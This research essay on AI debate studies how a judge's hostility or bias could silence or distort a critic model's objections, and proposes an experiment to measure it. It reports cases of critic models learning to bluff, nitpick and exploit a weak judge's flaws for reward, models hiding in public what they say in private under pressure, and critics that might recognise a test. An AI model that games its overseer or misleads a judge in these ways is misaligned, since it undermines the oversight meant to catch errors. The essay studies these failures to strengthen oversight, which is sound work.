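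Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a fact without believing it. To test whether the fact could still affect the answer, they artificially strengthened it in the model's internal activity. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one again in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error touch. The intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

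If a critic behaves the same way, it could drop its objection about the missing zero while still computing that zero solves the equation. Its silence would then be poor evidence that the proposer's answer is right. The objection might also be recoverable from the critic's internal activity, without training a better critic. But the experiment covers simple facts that the models already knew. A critic under pressure might never do the work needed to find an error in a proof, and then there would be no objection to recover.

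A low score does not prove that the model no longer believes the fact. In one experimental condition, a coordinator told every agent to state the wrong answer regardless of what it believed. The models almost always complied, and the original fact almost disappeared from the internal activity of three of them. A model that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer. A judge who orders a critic to withdraw a point might also stop the critic from working out its own answer, which would be harder to reverse than reluctance to speak.

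The experiment also gives mixed evidence on how easily a judge could make a critic yield. A single scripted agent changed a model's answer at most 10% of the time, and a judge is usually alone. But a judge has authority that an equal lacks, and the coordinator's success suggests that authority matters. Seeing its own earlier answer made a model more resistant in three cases out of four, with the largest effect in Qwen3.5-4B. Llama was the exception and gave in more often. A critic whose first objection stays in the transcript might therefore hold its position better than one that reads only the judge's response.

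### Rudeness among people

Experiments on people suggest that hostility can make them put in less effort and share less information. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Baron published experiments on destructive criticism, meaning harsh and inconsiderate comments that blame the person for poor work. Students who received it felt angrier and tenser than those who received constructive criticism, and said they would be more likely to avoid or resist the critic in future disagreements than to work with them. In another experiment, students who received destructive criticism set lower goals for later tasks and felt less confident about them.

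Riskin and colleagues tested how rudeness affects medical teams' performance in a randomised trial published in 2015. Twenty-four teams from neonatal intensive care units treated a simulated premature baby whose condition was worsening. Some heard mildly rude comments from a visiting expert, and the others heard neutral ones. Assessors who did not know which teams had heard the rude comments rated those teams lower on diagnosis and treatment. These teams also shared less information and asked for less help, which seemed to account for much of the drop in performance. A hostile judge might similarly lead a critic to share less information.

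The same result may not hold for language models. Rudeness can affect people's work through anger, stress and distraction, and nobody has established that models have equivalent states with the same effects. People also remember an insult in later tasks, while an insult can affect a model's later work only if it stays in the model's context or becomes part of its training. But models learn from human writing, in which people often back down when someone in authority insults them, and many models are also rewarded in further training for pleasing the user. A critic could therefore copy the human response without sharing its causes. It could also respond in a way that people do not, as when flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy more than a threat did.

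## What critics learn when trained against an imperfect judge

Training turns the judge's verdicts into rewards, so a judge can change how a critic argues without ever writing anything to it. In the training runs published so far, critics mostly learned to object more, even to correct answers. A judge hostile to critics would reward different behaviour, but the critic would learn it through the same process.

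### How a verdict becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out different responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. For a critic, one step usually works roughly like this:

1. The proposer answers a question, and the critic writes several critiques of that answer.
2. The judge reads the answer with each critique and rules, and a program turns each ruling into a reward.
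3. The training algorithm compares each critique's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the above-average critiques more likely and the others less likely.

For the debate over x³ = 4x, the table shows invented rewards that three different judges might give for three critiques.

| Critique | Judge who checks | Judge swayed by forceful language | Judge who dismisses all criticism |
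|---|---|---|---|
| "Zero also solves the equation" | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| "This solution is a complete failure" | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| "The solution is correct" | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Training against the judge who checks makes the objection about zero more common. The judge swayed by forceful language gives that objection only an average reward, so training favours the empty attack instead. With the judge who dismisses everything, the critic would keep its old habits rather than learn to stay silent. This is the extreme case of a bias that shrinks the reward for accuracy. The critic would learn silence only if objecting earned less than conceding, as it can when failed objections are penalised.

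A critic may also learn a judge's weaknesses more easily than it learns to find errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares models trained on rewards from a judge with a model trained on rewards from an answer key. The judge-trained models' rewards carried over better to new problems. The paper suggests this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. If so, a critic could learn from fairly few debates what a judge penalizes, and then avoid it everywhere. Critics that are not trained on verdicts, such as those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cannot pick up habits this way.

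### Training a critic on competition mathematics

Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic, with separate instructions for each role. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy but soon exceeded it.

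The proposer wrote a solution to a competition problem, the critic responded, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remainder, so six votes for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic never saw anything the judge wrote, so a bias in the judge could affect it only through these rewards.

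For comparison, the team also trained a proposer without a critic and another with rewards from the answer key. The debate runs did not use the answer key for training, but the team used it to measure how well the judge was doing. Its measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if its rulings are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong:

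MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. The next table applies the formula to three imaginary judges, each ruling on 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
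|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 70 | 5 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Accepts too much | 75 | 20 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Rejects too much | 40 | 0 | 65% | 0.47 |

A judge biased against the critic would accept too much, while a judge that the critic can easily fool would reject too much. Both errors lower the MCC, so a drop in MCC alone does not show which side the judge favours.

On problems kept out of training, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth. Its effect over time was more important. Without a critic, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily and the proposer's accuracy declined after its peak, while adding a critic kept the MCC up for much longer and accuracy near its peak. On tasks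 with no answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not get worse if they train for too long.

Debate's two-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than the reported 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. The team acknowledged that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch training the proposer, so slower learning, rather than the critic's arguments, may explain some of the delay in the judge's decline.

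The runs without a critic give some idea of what could happen if a hostile judge silenced the critic. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had not changed, so the proposer must have learned to write solutions that the judge checked less carefully.

### What the critic learned to say

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even though its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. A critic instructed instead to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Both learned to object because conceding earns only the votes that would go against the proposer anyway, while an objection that wins one more vote out of eight earns an extra 0.125.

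Many of the objections were useful. The critic pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. In one published debate, the proposer had calculated a minimum from a boundary value without checking that the value was possible. The critic objected that at this value an equation has one real root, whereas the problem requires three positive ones. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer.

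The critic also nitpicked, for example by complaining that a problem did not say whether its numbers were real or complex. These complaints occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority. This behaviour fits the theoretical prediction that a critic that is not penalised for failed objections will attack every answer.

The scoring rule also discouraged some accurate criticism. Because the judge ruled only on the final answer, a critic that found a real gap in the reasoning behind a right answer was supposed to lose. A critic can therefore learn to ignore such gaps even if the judge applies the rules perfectly.

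Since the rewards outweighed the critic's instructions, they might also outweigh a judge's hostile remarks. Suppose a judge insults the critic but still rules for its valid objections. A critic that drops those objections would earn less reward than one that persists, so training should gradually teach the critic to ignore the insults. If the judge also rules against the valid objections, training would not have this corrective effect.

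The team also tested a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason step by step and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making confident accusations that had no basis in the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic's valid objections were mostly about numbers or expressions the proposer had copied incorrectly.

In another test, the team told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training still brought its accuracy to about the usual peak, because right answers won more often. When the team also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge believed them, so the rewards gave the critic no reason to stop.

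Letting the proposer reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable. Proposers trained this way were nearly as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no reply. However, the proposer also turned to forceful language and accusations against the critic in its replies.

In all the debate runs, the judge's instructions warned that the critic was "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct." The critic's default instructions did not tell it to do this, but it came to behave that way. The warning may have helped the judge resist nitpicking or led it to discount valid objections. Every run included the warning, so its effect is unknown.

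### Why learning to convince the judge was slow

A separate experiment tested whether the critic could learn to tell the judge the truth. The proposer stayed fixed, and the critic trained with help from the answer key under one of two reward rules. The first rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. The second rewarded the critic only when it got the judge to reach the correct verdict, and the critic improved slowly.

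The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but had trouble writing critiques that changed the judge's verdict. The paper suggests that the judge may have been too stubborn to revise its first assessment, or too inconsistent to give a clear signal. Suppose an inconsistent judge's votes each favour a good critique with probability 0.6 and a poor one with probability 0.4. With eight votes each, the poor critique will get more votes than the good one about 14% of the time, and they will tie another 14% of the time. Collecting more votes would make both outcomes less likely, but it would not help with a stubborn judge, which gives both critiques the same result every time.

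If stubbornness was the cause, this experiment is the closest evidence from these runs that a judge who discounts criticism can slow a critic's learning. But the team did not investigate the cause, and the critic's task was unusual because it had to persuade the judge to accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones. An ordinary critic gets no reward for defending the proposer.

### Limiting the critic's length

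The good results depended on a restriction that applied to the critic but not to the proposer's solution. The preliminary runs in which long critiques persuaded the judge lacked this restriction. The proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to the team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The post attributes part of the critic's advantage to being able to read the finished solution and tailor its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack the critic might make.

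The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. With the limit, the critic no longer won almost automatically, although at 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated again.

A penalty on only one side can therefore make debate work better. Unlike a penalty for failed criticism, this one depends only on the number of words, so the critic can avoid it without dropping an objection or guessing what the judge will believe. For example, the objection "Zero also solves the equation, and dividing by x removed it" fits easily within 50 words.

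The team warns that the length limits can stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error in a long argument, and adds in its blog post that the judge could then miss flaws it would otherwise have caught. On these mathematics problems, the three limits led to similar peak accuracy, so the shortest one had no obvious drawback. A short limit could do more harm on tasks where the critic has to present a lot of evidence.

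### When answers improve but criticism does not

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes another team's concurrent training runs, which had a similar design but a less encouraging result. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. These runs used easier mathematics problems, most of which the model could solve before training, and limited how long the model could reason.

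The proposer can still improve if spurious critiques take about the same number of votes from every answer, because right answers keep their advantage over wrong ones. High proposer accuracy is therefore not evidence that the critiques were good.

Whether this matters depends on what developers use debate for. The Google DeepMind team planned to discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. In its blog post, the team compared the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and accepted that the critic may lie if this leads to better answers. But someone who reads the critiques to decide whether to trust an answer needs them to be accurate. The team also regarded the critic's empty, emphatic attacks as one of the method's main weaknesses.

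### Whether the critic needs training

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied best-of-n, a substitute for training that takes less compute. The method generates many responses and keeps the one the judge rates highest. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each answer. The questions covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. A weaker model then judged every answer together with each of its critiques.

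On the programming questions, choosing answers by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Using the critic's highest-rated critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no measurable difference, though the margins of error were too wide to rule out a small benefit.

This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a fixed critic helped no more than having no critic, so the team concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. One possible reason is that best-of-n only selects among answers the model already produces, while a proposer in training can develop new ways to get past a fixed critic. Whether the critic needs training matters when judges are biased, because a fixed critic cannot learn from their verdicts.

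Averages also hid large differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, choosing the critiques that the judge rated highest did improve the answers, because the better critiques found inputs on which the program failed. In one example, an ordinary critique found no such input, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tested a case with two branches of length one and said the program's answer of 6 should be 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the correct value is 5. A critique can therefore lead the judge to the right verdict and still contain an error that the judge rewards.

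The critics in this experiment wrote without reasoning privately first, so they often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. The researchers observed that the judge was then suspicious of the real flaw too. This distrust differs from prejudice because the critic caused it, but it can have the same effect on the verdict. A critic that reasons privately before writing could avoid much of this distrust.

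### An earlier experiment with a corrected judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, now a very old and small model, and argued for opposing answers to questions about stories the judge had not read. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. It also led the debaters to quote 96% more words, while consultants trained with the same judge used fewer quotations and repeated themselves more.

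Most of the benefit seems to have come from evidence rather than criticism of the opponent. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, in which neither side could respond, produced equally accurate verdicts. The experiment therefore shows that training can improve how debaters support an answer, but it provides little evidence about how they learn to find errors.

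The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge. Their win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues took this as a sign that the debaters had learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants had learned what appealed to one judge. Success with a second judge does not prove this, however, because different judges can share a weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which studies training without debate, found that the outputs models had learned to produce to exploit one judge also scored well with a different judge on a common benchmark.

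None of these teams deliberately biased a judge against the proposer or the critic. Arnesen and colleagues tried to make their judge less biased. It originally agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so they retrained it to be less sycophantic before training the debaters. In a related experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues deliberately made judges lenient on a topic, rather than towards a role, when training a critic that tended to accept false claims on that topic. The less often the judge penalised this tendency, the more slowly the critic unlearned it, though the leniency also made the rewards noisier, which may have contributed to the delay. If the same holds for a critic that has learned to keep quiet, it might resume criticising very slowly when a hostile judge is replaced with one that only sometimes rewards valid objections.

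## How to measure the effect on criticism

Nobody appears to have run the study proposed here, but researchers have used most of its parts separately. The study would give a critic answers whose errors the researchers know, vary only how the judge behaves, and count the errors the critic reports. A second round of judging would then separate the harm caused by worse criticism from the harm caused by unfair verdicts.

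### Answers with known errors

Half of the answers should contain one planted error and half should be correct. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) includes a test of this kind, built from medical physics calculations. A program works through a calculation step by step and, in half the cases, inserts a mistake such as leaving out a correction factor. The mistake must change the result of its own step and push the final result outside the accepted margin. Every later step uses the wrong result, as on a real worksheet. A model then labels the calculation right or wrong and, if it is wrong, identifies the first wrong step. The program records where it put the error, so it can score the reply without a human or model grader.

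In the debate over x³ = 4x, the planted error would be the division by x. The matching correct answer would factorise the equation as x(x − 2)(x + 2) = 0 and keep all three solutions.

The test must include correct answers because a critic that attacks everything would also find many of the errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors and made 512 comments. Without reasoning, the same model caught 66 and made 704. Nobody checked the other comments, so it is unclear how many were false accusations. *RPCBench* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models a sound and a faulty version of the same request. Across 4,400 pairs of responses, models identified the fault 49.45% of the time and objected to the sound version only 0.55% of the time.

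The errors also have to be hard enough that a critic misses some under a neutral judge. Otherwise, a small effect of hostility may not show up. Models caught the errors in Litvak's first set so easily that the set could not distinguish between the models, and he made the test harder partly by deleting information from the papers. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Mansuri and colleagues' agents withheld disagreement most when their evidence was weak, so the set should include errors that a critic would suspect but could not easily prove.

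Planted errors may still be easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on answers a model drew from databases. Checks that relied on a model judge held back 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors of the kinds they covered. The overall score held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. A study of hostile judges should therefore add a second set of wrong answers, which models gave without being asked to make mistakes, on problems with known solutions.

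### Six kinds of judge

The researchers would randomly assign each debate to one of six kinds of judge. Every judge except the silent one would speak after the proposer answers, before the critic writes anything, and again between the critic's turns.

| Judge's conduct | What the critic reads |
|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing from the judge |
| Neutral | "Say exactly which step you dispute." |
| Harsh to both | The same request with an insult, and a similar insult to the proposer |
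| Hostile to the critic | The same request with an insult, and a civil remark to the proposer |
| Hostile to the proposer | The neutral request, and an insult to the proposer |
| Announced sanction | The neutral request, and a warning that each rejected objection will lower the critic's score |

Comparing the neutral judge with the silent one shows the effect of any remark, including a helpful one. The announced-sanction condition differs from the neutral condition only in the warning of a penalty. The penalty would come off the critic's score after the debate, because taking away a turn would reduce criticism simply by giving the critic fewer chances to speak.

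A judge who insults only the critic is both harsh and one-sided, and harshness and one-sidedness could have different effects. Suppose the critic finds 70% of errors under a neutral judge, 66% under a judge who is harsh to both the critic and the proposer, and 60% under a judge who is harsh only to the critic. Harshness accounts for 4 points of the loss. The critic reads the same insults in the last two conditions, so the other 6 points come from the proposer's better treatment. If the critic also found 60% under the judge who is harsh to both, one-sidedness would add nothing, and a rule requiring equal treatment would not help.

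The condition in which the judge is hostile to the proposer tests how being favoured affects the critic. A favoured critic might search harder for errors or make more careless accusations. The judge's insults could also change how the proposer replies, and therefore what the critic has to answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the critic's first turn, which comes before any reply, and using the same prepared answers in every condition.

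The insults should not change the content of the remarks. One model could write a neutral remark and another could add the insult, much as a model rewrote speeches for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. That study also required both sides of every debate to pass a quality check based on a rubric for competitive debating. It kept only the rewrites that swayed a test judge, but a study of hostility should keep every rewrite that preserves the content, or it will overstate the effect. It should also use many different insults, since the effect of threats on exam accuracy varied from one test to the next.

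The critic's instructions must let it accept a correct answer and change its mind. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic recorded whether it agreed with the answer before the speeches began, and could not switch afterwards. An early record would be a useful baseline in this study, but a ban on switching would prevent the concessions the study is meant to detect.

### Scoring the critic

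Five outcomes together describe the quality of the criticism. The examples use invented numbers for 100 answers with a planted error and 100 correct answers.

| Outcome | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | planted errors reported / all planted errors | 70/100 = 70% |
| False accusations | accusations that match no real error / all accusations | 30/100 = 30% |
| Precision of location | reported errors placed at the right step / planted errors reported | 56/70 = 80% |
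| Concession rate | flawed answers the critic finally accepts / all flawed answers | 15/100 = 15% |
| Lost objections | correct first-turn objections dropped later / correct first-turn objections | 12/60 = 20% |

A critic doesn't need to repeat an objection that nobody disputes. An objection should count as lost only if the critic withdraws it, reduces it to a matter of presentation, or stops defending it after the proposer or judge challenges it.

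The share of a critic's accusations that are false depends on how many of the answers are wrong. In Nusrat's test, the five best models caught at least 96.7% of planted errors and rejected at most 4% of correct calculations. Suppose a critic catches 97% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of correct ones. If half the answers are wrong, about 4% of its accusations are false, but if only 1% of the answers are wrong, about 80% of its accusations are false. Researchers should therefore also report the share of correct answers that the critic rejects, which does not depend on how many answers are wrong.

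Ma and colleagues' behavioural scores and Yao and colleagues' disagreement collapse rate cannot replace these counts, because neither records which errors a critic reported.

### Missed errors and unsaid errors

If the critic reports fewer errors under a hostile judge, it may have missed the others or decided not to mention them. To find out which, the researchers would ask it for a private critique just before each public turn. The critic would read the same transcript and list every error it sees. The researchers would keep this list out of the debate and tell the critic beforehand that neither the judge nor the proposer will read it.

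*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) used this method with ten models in role-played discussions, such as whether to submit a manuscript. At each turn, a model gave both an off-the-record response and a public one. Without added pressure, the two responses took different sides about 3% of the time. When a model stood to gain from agreeing publicly or lose from disagreeing, the rate rose to roughly 40%, though it varied widely between models. When open disagreement could harm the speaker's future prospects, the rate was 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A study of hostile judges should therefore test several critics, because an average could fail to describe any of them well.

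The next table continues the invented example, in which the critic finds 70% of errors under the neutral judge and 60% under the hostile one.

| What happened to the planted error | Neutral judge | Judge hostile to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| The critic reported it in the debate | 70% | 60% |
| The critic named it only in private | 5% | 13% |
| The critic did not name it | 25% | 27% |

Of the 10 points lost, 8 come from errors that the critic found but didn't report, and 2 come from errors it missed. Better reasoning would help such a critic little, but hiding the judge's remarks might restore most of the lost criticism. The private request also gives the critic a second chance to search, so some errors will appear only in its private answer even without pressure, and the neutral condition measures how many.

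Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that an off-the-record response does not reveal what a model believes, because the model might write secret doubts when the situation seems to call for them. Planted errors reduce this problem. If a critic names the faulty step in private, it has produced the information the judge needed, whatever it believes. But researchers should not supply the private view themselves. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private opinions that conflicted with a group norm, and the agents conformed in public 64% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. This result shows how models act out a concealed opinion, which may differ from how they treat an error they have found.

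Pressure can also change the private answer. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them kept asserting a false answer. With three such agents, the others gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Even when their private answer was right, they openly rejected the false claim only 61.9% of the time. A judge who keeps insisting that the proposer is right might persuade the critic as well as silence it. If the critic named an error in its first private critique but not in later ones, the researchers should record the error as abandoned rather than missed.

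Huang and colleagues questioned their agents only between rounds, so an agent's private answer could reflect messages that arrived after it had spoken. Researchers can avoid this by questioning the critic just before its turn. Some critics reason in text that the other participants cannot see, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and researchers could search that text for the planted error without asking an extra question. For open models, they could also examine internal activity, as Ni and Zou did.

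### Separating worse criticism from unfair verdicts

Verdict bias is the change in a judge's ruling when researchers swap the debaters' sides, names or order and leave the content of their arguments alone. For a swap of sides, the debate can take the form of two opposing claims, such as "zero is a solution" and "zero is not a solution", so that either speech can carry the label "critic". Then:

verdict bias = P(a speech wins | labelled "proposer") − P(the same speech wins | labelled "critic")

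If the same speeches win 45% of the time when labeled as the critic's and 60% under the other label, the bias against the critic is 15 points.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often swapping the order of two answers makes a judge's preferences inconsistent. Even the best of the 13 general-purpose models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. This rate includes random variation as well as a preference for one position, so a study of bias also needs the signed difference above, averaged over repeated rulings. Order effects also differ between judges. Rahman and colleagues found that speaking order affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than that of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

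Swap tests measure the judge but not the damage to the criticism. To measure that damage, researchers would remove the judge's remarks from the finished transcripts and give the transcripts to a fresh judge with neutral instructions. If this judge is less accurate on transcripts from hostile debates than on the others, the arguments themselves must have become less useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides a precedent, as it changed the judge's model and instructions and reran only the verdicts on the same speeches.

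In the full comparison, a neutral and a hostile judge each rule on both sets of cleaned transcripts. The table gives invented figures for their accuracy.

| Transcripts | Neutral judge rules | Hostile judge rules |
|---|---|---|
| The critic faced a neutral judge | 80% | 70% |
| The critic faced a hostile judge | 72% | 58% |

Accuracy falls by 22 points between the fully neutral debate and the fully hostile one. Worse criticism alone lowers accuracy by 8 points (80 − 72), and unfair judging alone lowers it by 10 (80 − 70). The other 4 points are lost only when both occur, perhaps because a hostile judge finds weakened criticism easier to dismiss. Replacing the judge before the verdict would recover 14 of the 22 points (72 − 58), but not the 8 lost to worse criticism.

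The fresh judge should be the same model as the original. A stronger model would find more errors without the critic's help, as the replacement judge in the precedent did, which could hide a decline in the criticism.

Even after the researchers delete the judge's lines from a transcript, the critic's replies can reveal the judge's hostility. For example, a critic may have written "I apologise for wasting the judge's time", which may also lower the fresh judge's opinion of the critic. But deleting the apology would remove part of the change that the study is meant to measure. The researchers could have the transcript judged with and without the apology and report the difference.

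Accuracy, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, describes only the verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that it is the wrong measure for comparing protocols. A judge who believes whatever a model says will be accurate as long as the model usually tells the truth, even though nobody is overseeing it. They propose measuring how much more an agent earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

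agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Each *p* is the probability that the judge assigns to an answer after hearing the agent argue for it. If these are 0.8 for the true answer and 0.6 for the false one, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29.

A critic's incentive to be accurate is the difference between its probability of winning with a real error and its probability of winning with a groundless complaint. Researchers could measure this by giving every judge the same set of real and invented objections. They should subtract the probabilities themselves, not their logarithms, because the difference between the logarithms can grow when bias makes both probabilities small.

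### How many debates the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in error-finding from 70% to 60%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for two independent groups gives the number of debates in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 353 debates for each kind of judge must all contain a planted error. With an equal number of debates about correct answers and six kinds of judge, the study needs 353 × 2 × 6 = 4,236 debates. Testing five comparisons at the 1% level, to allow for the number of tests, raises the 353 to about 526. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% at the 5% level would take about 1,370 debates with a planted error for each kind of judge.

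Using the same answers under every judge can reduce these numbers. Suppose that hostility makes the critic miss the error in 15% of the flawed answers, where it would otherwise have found it, and find the error in another 5%, where it would otherwise have missed it. The share of errors found still falls by 10 points, but about 155 flawed answers are enough if the critic debates each one under both judges. The reduction disappears if the critic's results on the same answer vary as much as its results on different ones.

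*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used this kind of pairing with just under 1,000 programming problems. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the smallest effects it could reliably detect were about 3.3 and 4.6 points. A study that finds no effect of hostility should also report the smallest effect it could reliably detect, so that readers know how large an effect it could have missed. Repeated debates about one problem do not count as new problems.

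### What could distort the results

A model grader may have biases of its own. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors, one at a time, in copies of a project that model graders had given an average of 95%. Only one error, passing off random numbers as real data, changed the marks substantially. A copy that wrongly claimed to estimate a causal effect still scored 93%. An overall mark can therefore hide a serious error, and a grader asked to rate a critique's "quality" might respond more to its confidence than to its content.

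A safer method would be to ask the critic for the number of the disputed step whenever it makes an accusation, and have a program compare that number with the location of the planted error. The form should not require an accusation, because a compulsory field could prompt objections the critic would otherwise have withheld. If a model has to interpret free text, it should not be told which judge the critic faced, and a model from another family should check a sample. Huang and colleagues checked 200 private answers this way. The two graders agreed on 87.5% of them, and using the second grader's labels would have lowered the main result from 60.5% to 57.8%. Human graders also need checking, since Feng and colleagues found people inconsistent in about a third of their comparisons on difficult cases.

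Scripted hostility may also differ from real hostility. A judge told to insult the critic will do so regularly and plainly, while a judge with a real bias might only sound impatient or keep asking one side for more proof. A critic might also recognise the insults as a test and hold firm because it expects someone to check its behaviour. Milder remarks and realistic tasks would make this less likely, and researchers could check the critic's private reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. If critics that mention a test behave differently from the rest, the average effect would be a poor guide to how critics behave in ordinary use.

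Audits of what judges write without prompting would show how realistic the scripted remarks are. The nearest example, from outside AI oversight, is *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played the judge, lawyers and defendant in criminal trials. Three legal experts compared 20 simulated trials with the real trial records for the same cases, without being told which was which.

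| Aspect of the judge's conduct | Simulated judge better | No difference | Human judge better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial remarks during the debate | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Neutrality and control of procedure | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The simulated judge did worse on impartial remarks in only two of the 20 trials. This is mildly reassuring, but the ratings compare the two judges in each trial with each other, so both could have been partial. Zhang and colleagues had also defined the judge's role as neutral. They suggest that limited control over the simulated judge's tone may explain why impartial remarks were among its weaker points. The ratings do not show whether any remark changed what the lawyers argued.

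An audit for AI debate would instead count hostile remarks. Judges with ordinary instructions would comment on several hundred debates, and raters who do not know which answers are correct would mark each remark as civil or hostile and record its target. The audit could start with transcripts from experiments that let the judge speak, such as those of Michael and colleagues. If judges disparage critics in only one debate out of 500, even a large effect on criticism would do little harm overall. But the harm would fall on the debates where the judge most needs the critic if judges are hostile mainly when the critic is right and they have not understood the objection.

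## Protocol designs that protect the critic

A hostile judge can harm the critic through its remarks, its verdicts or its sanctions, and most protocol designs block only one of these. Researchers have tested some of the designs, but only for their effect on how accurate or consistent judges are, so how well each would protect a critic still has to be inferred.

### Keeping the judge's remarks away from the critic

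The simplest design keeps the judge silent until the verdict, so the critic never reads an insult or a threat from it. Judges seem to lose little accuracy this way, since Khan and colleagues' human judges did as well without asking questions as when they could ask them. But silence does not make the verdict, or the training reward based on it, any fairer.

A silent judge also cannot reveal what it has misunderstood. In the debate over x³ = 4x, a judge might reject the solution x = 0 because it confuses substituting zero into the equation with dividing by zero, which isn't allowed. A single question from the judge would expose this confusion. Without such questions, the critic has to guess which misunderstandings are likely and use some of its words to prevent them.

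Developers could instead let the judge speak, but only after the critic has written its first critique:

1. The proposer gives its answer.
2. The critic writes a critique before the judge has said anything.
3. A program saves the critique so that nobody can alter it.
4. The judge may comment, and both debaters reply.
5. Whoever gives the verdict reads the saved critique along with everything that followed.

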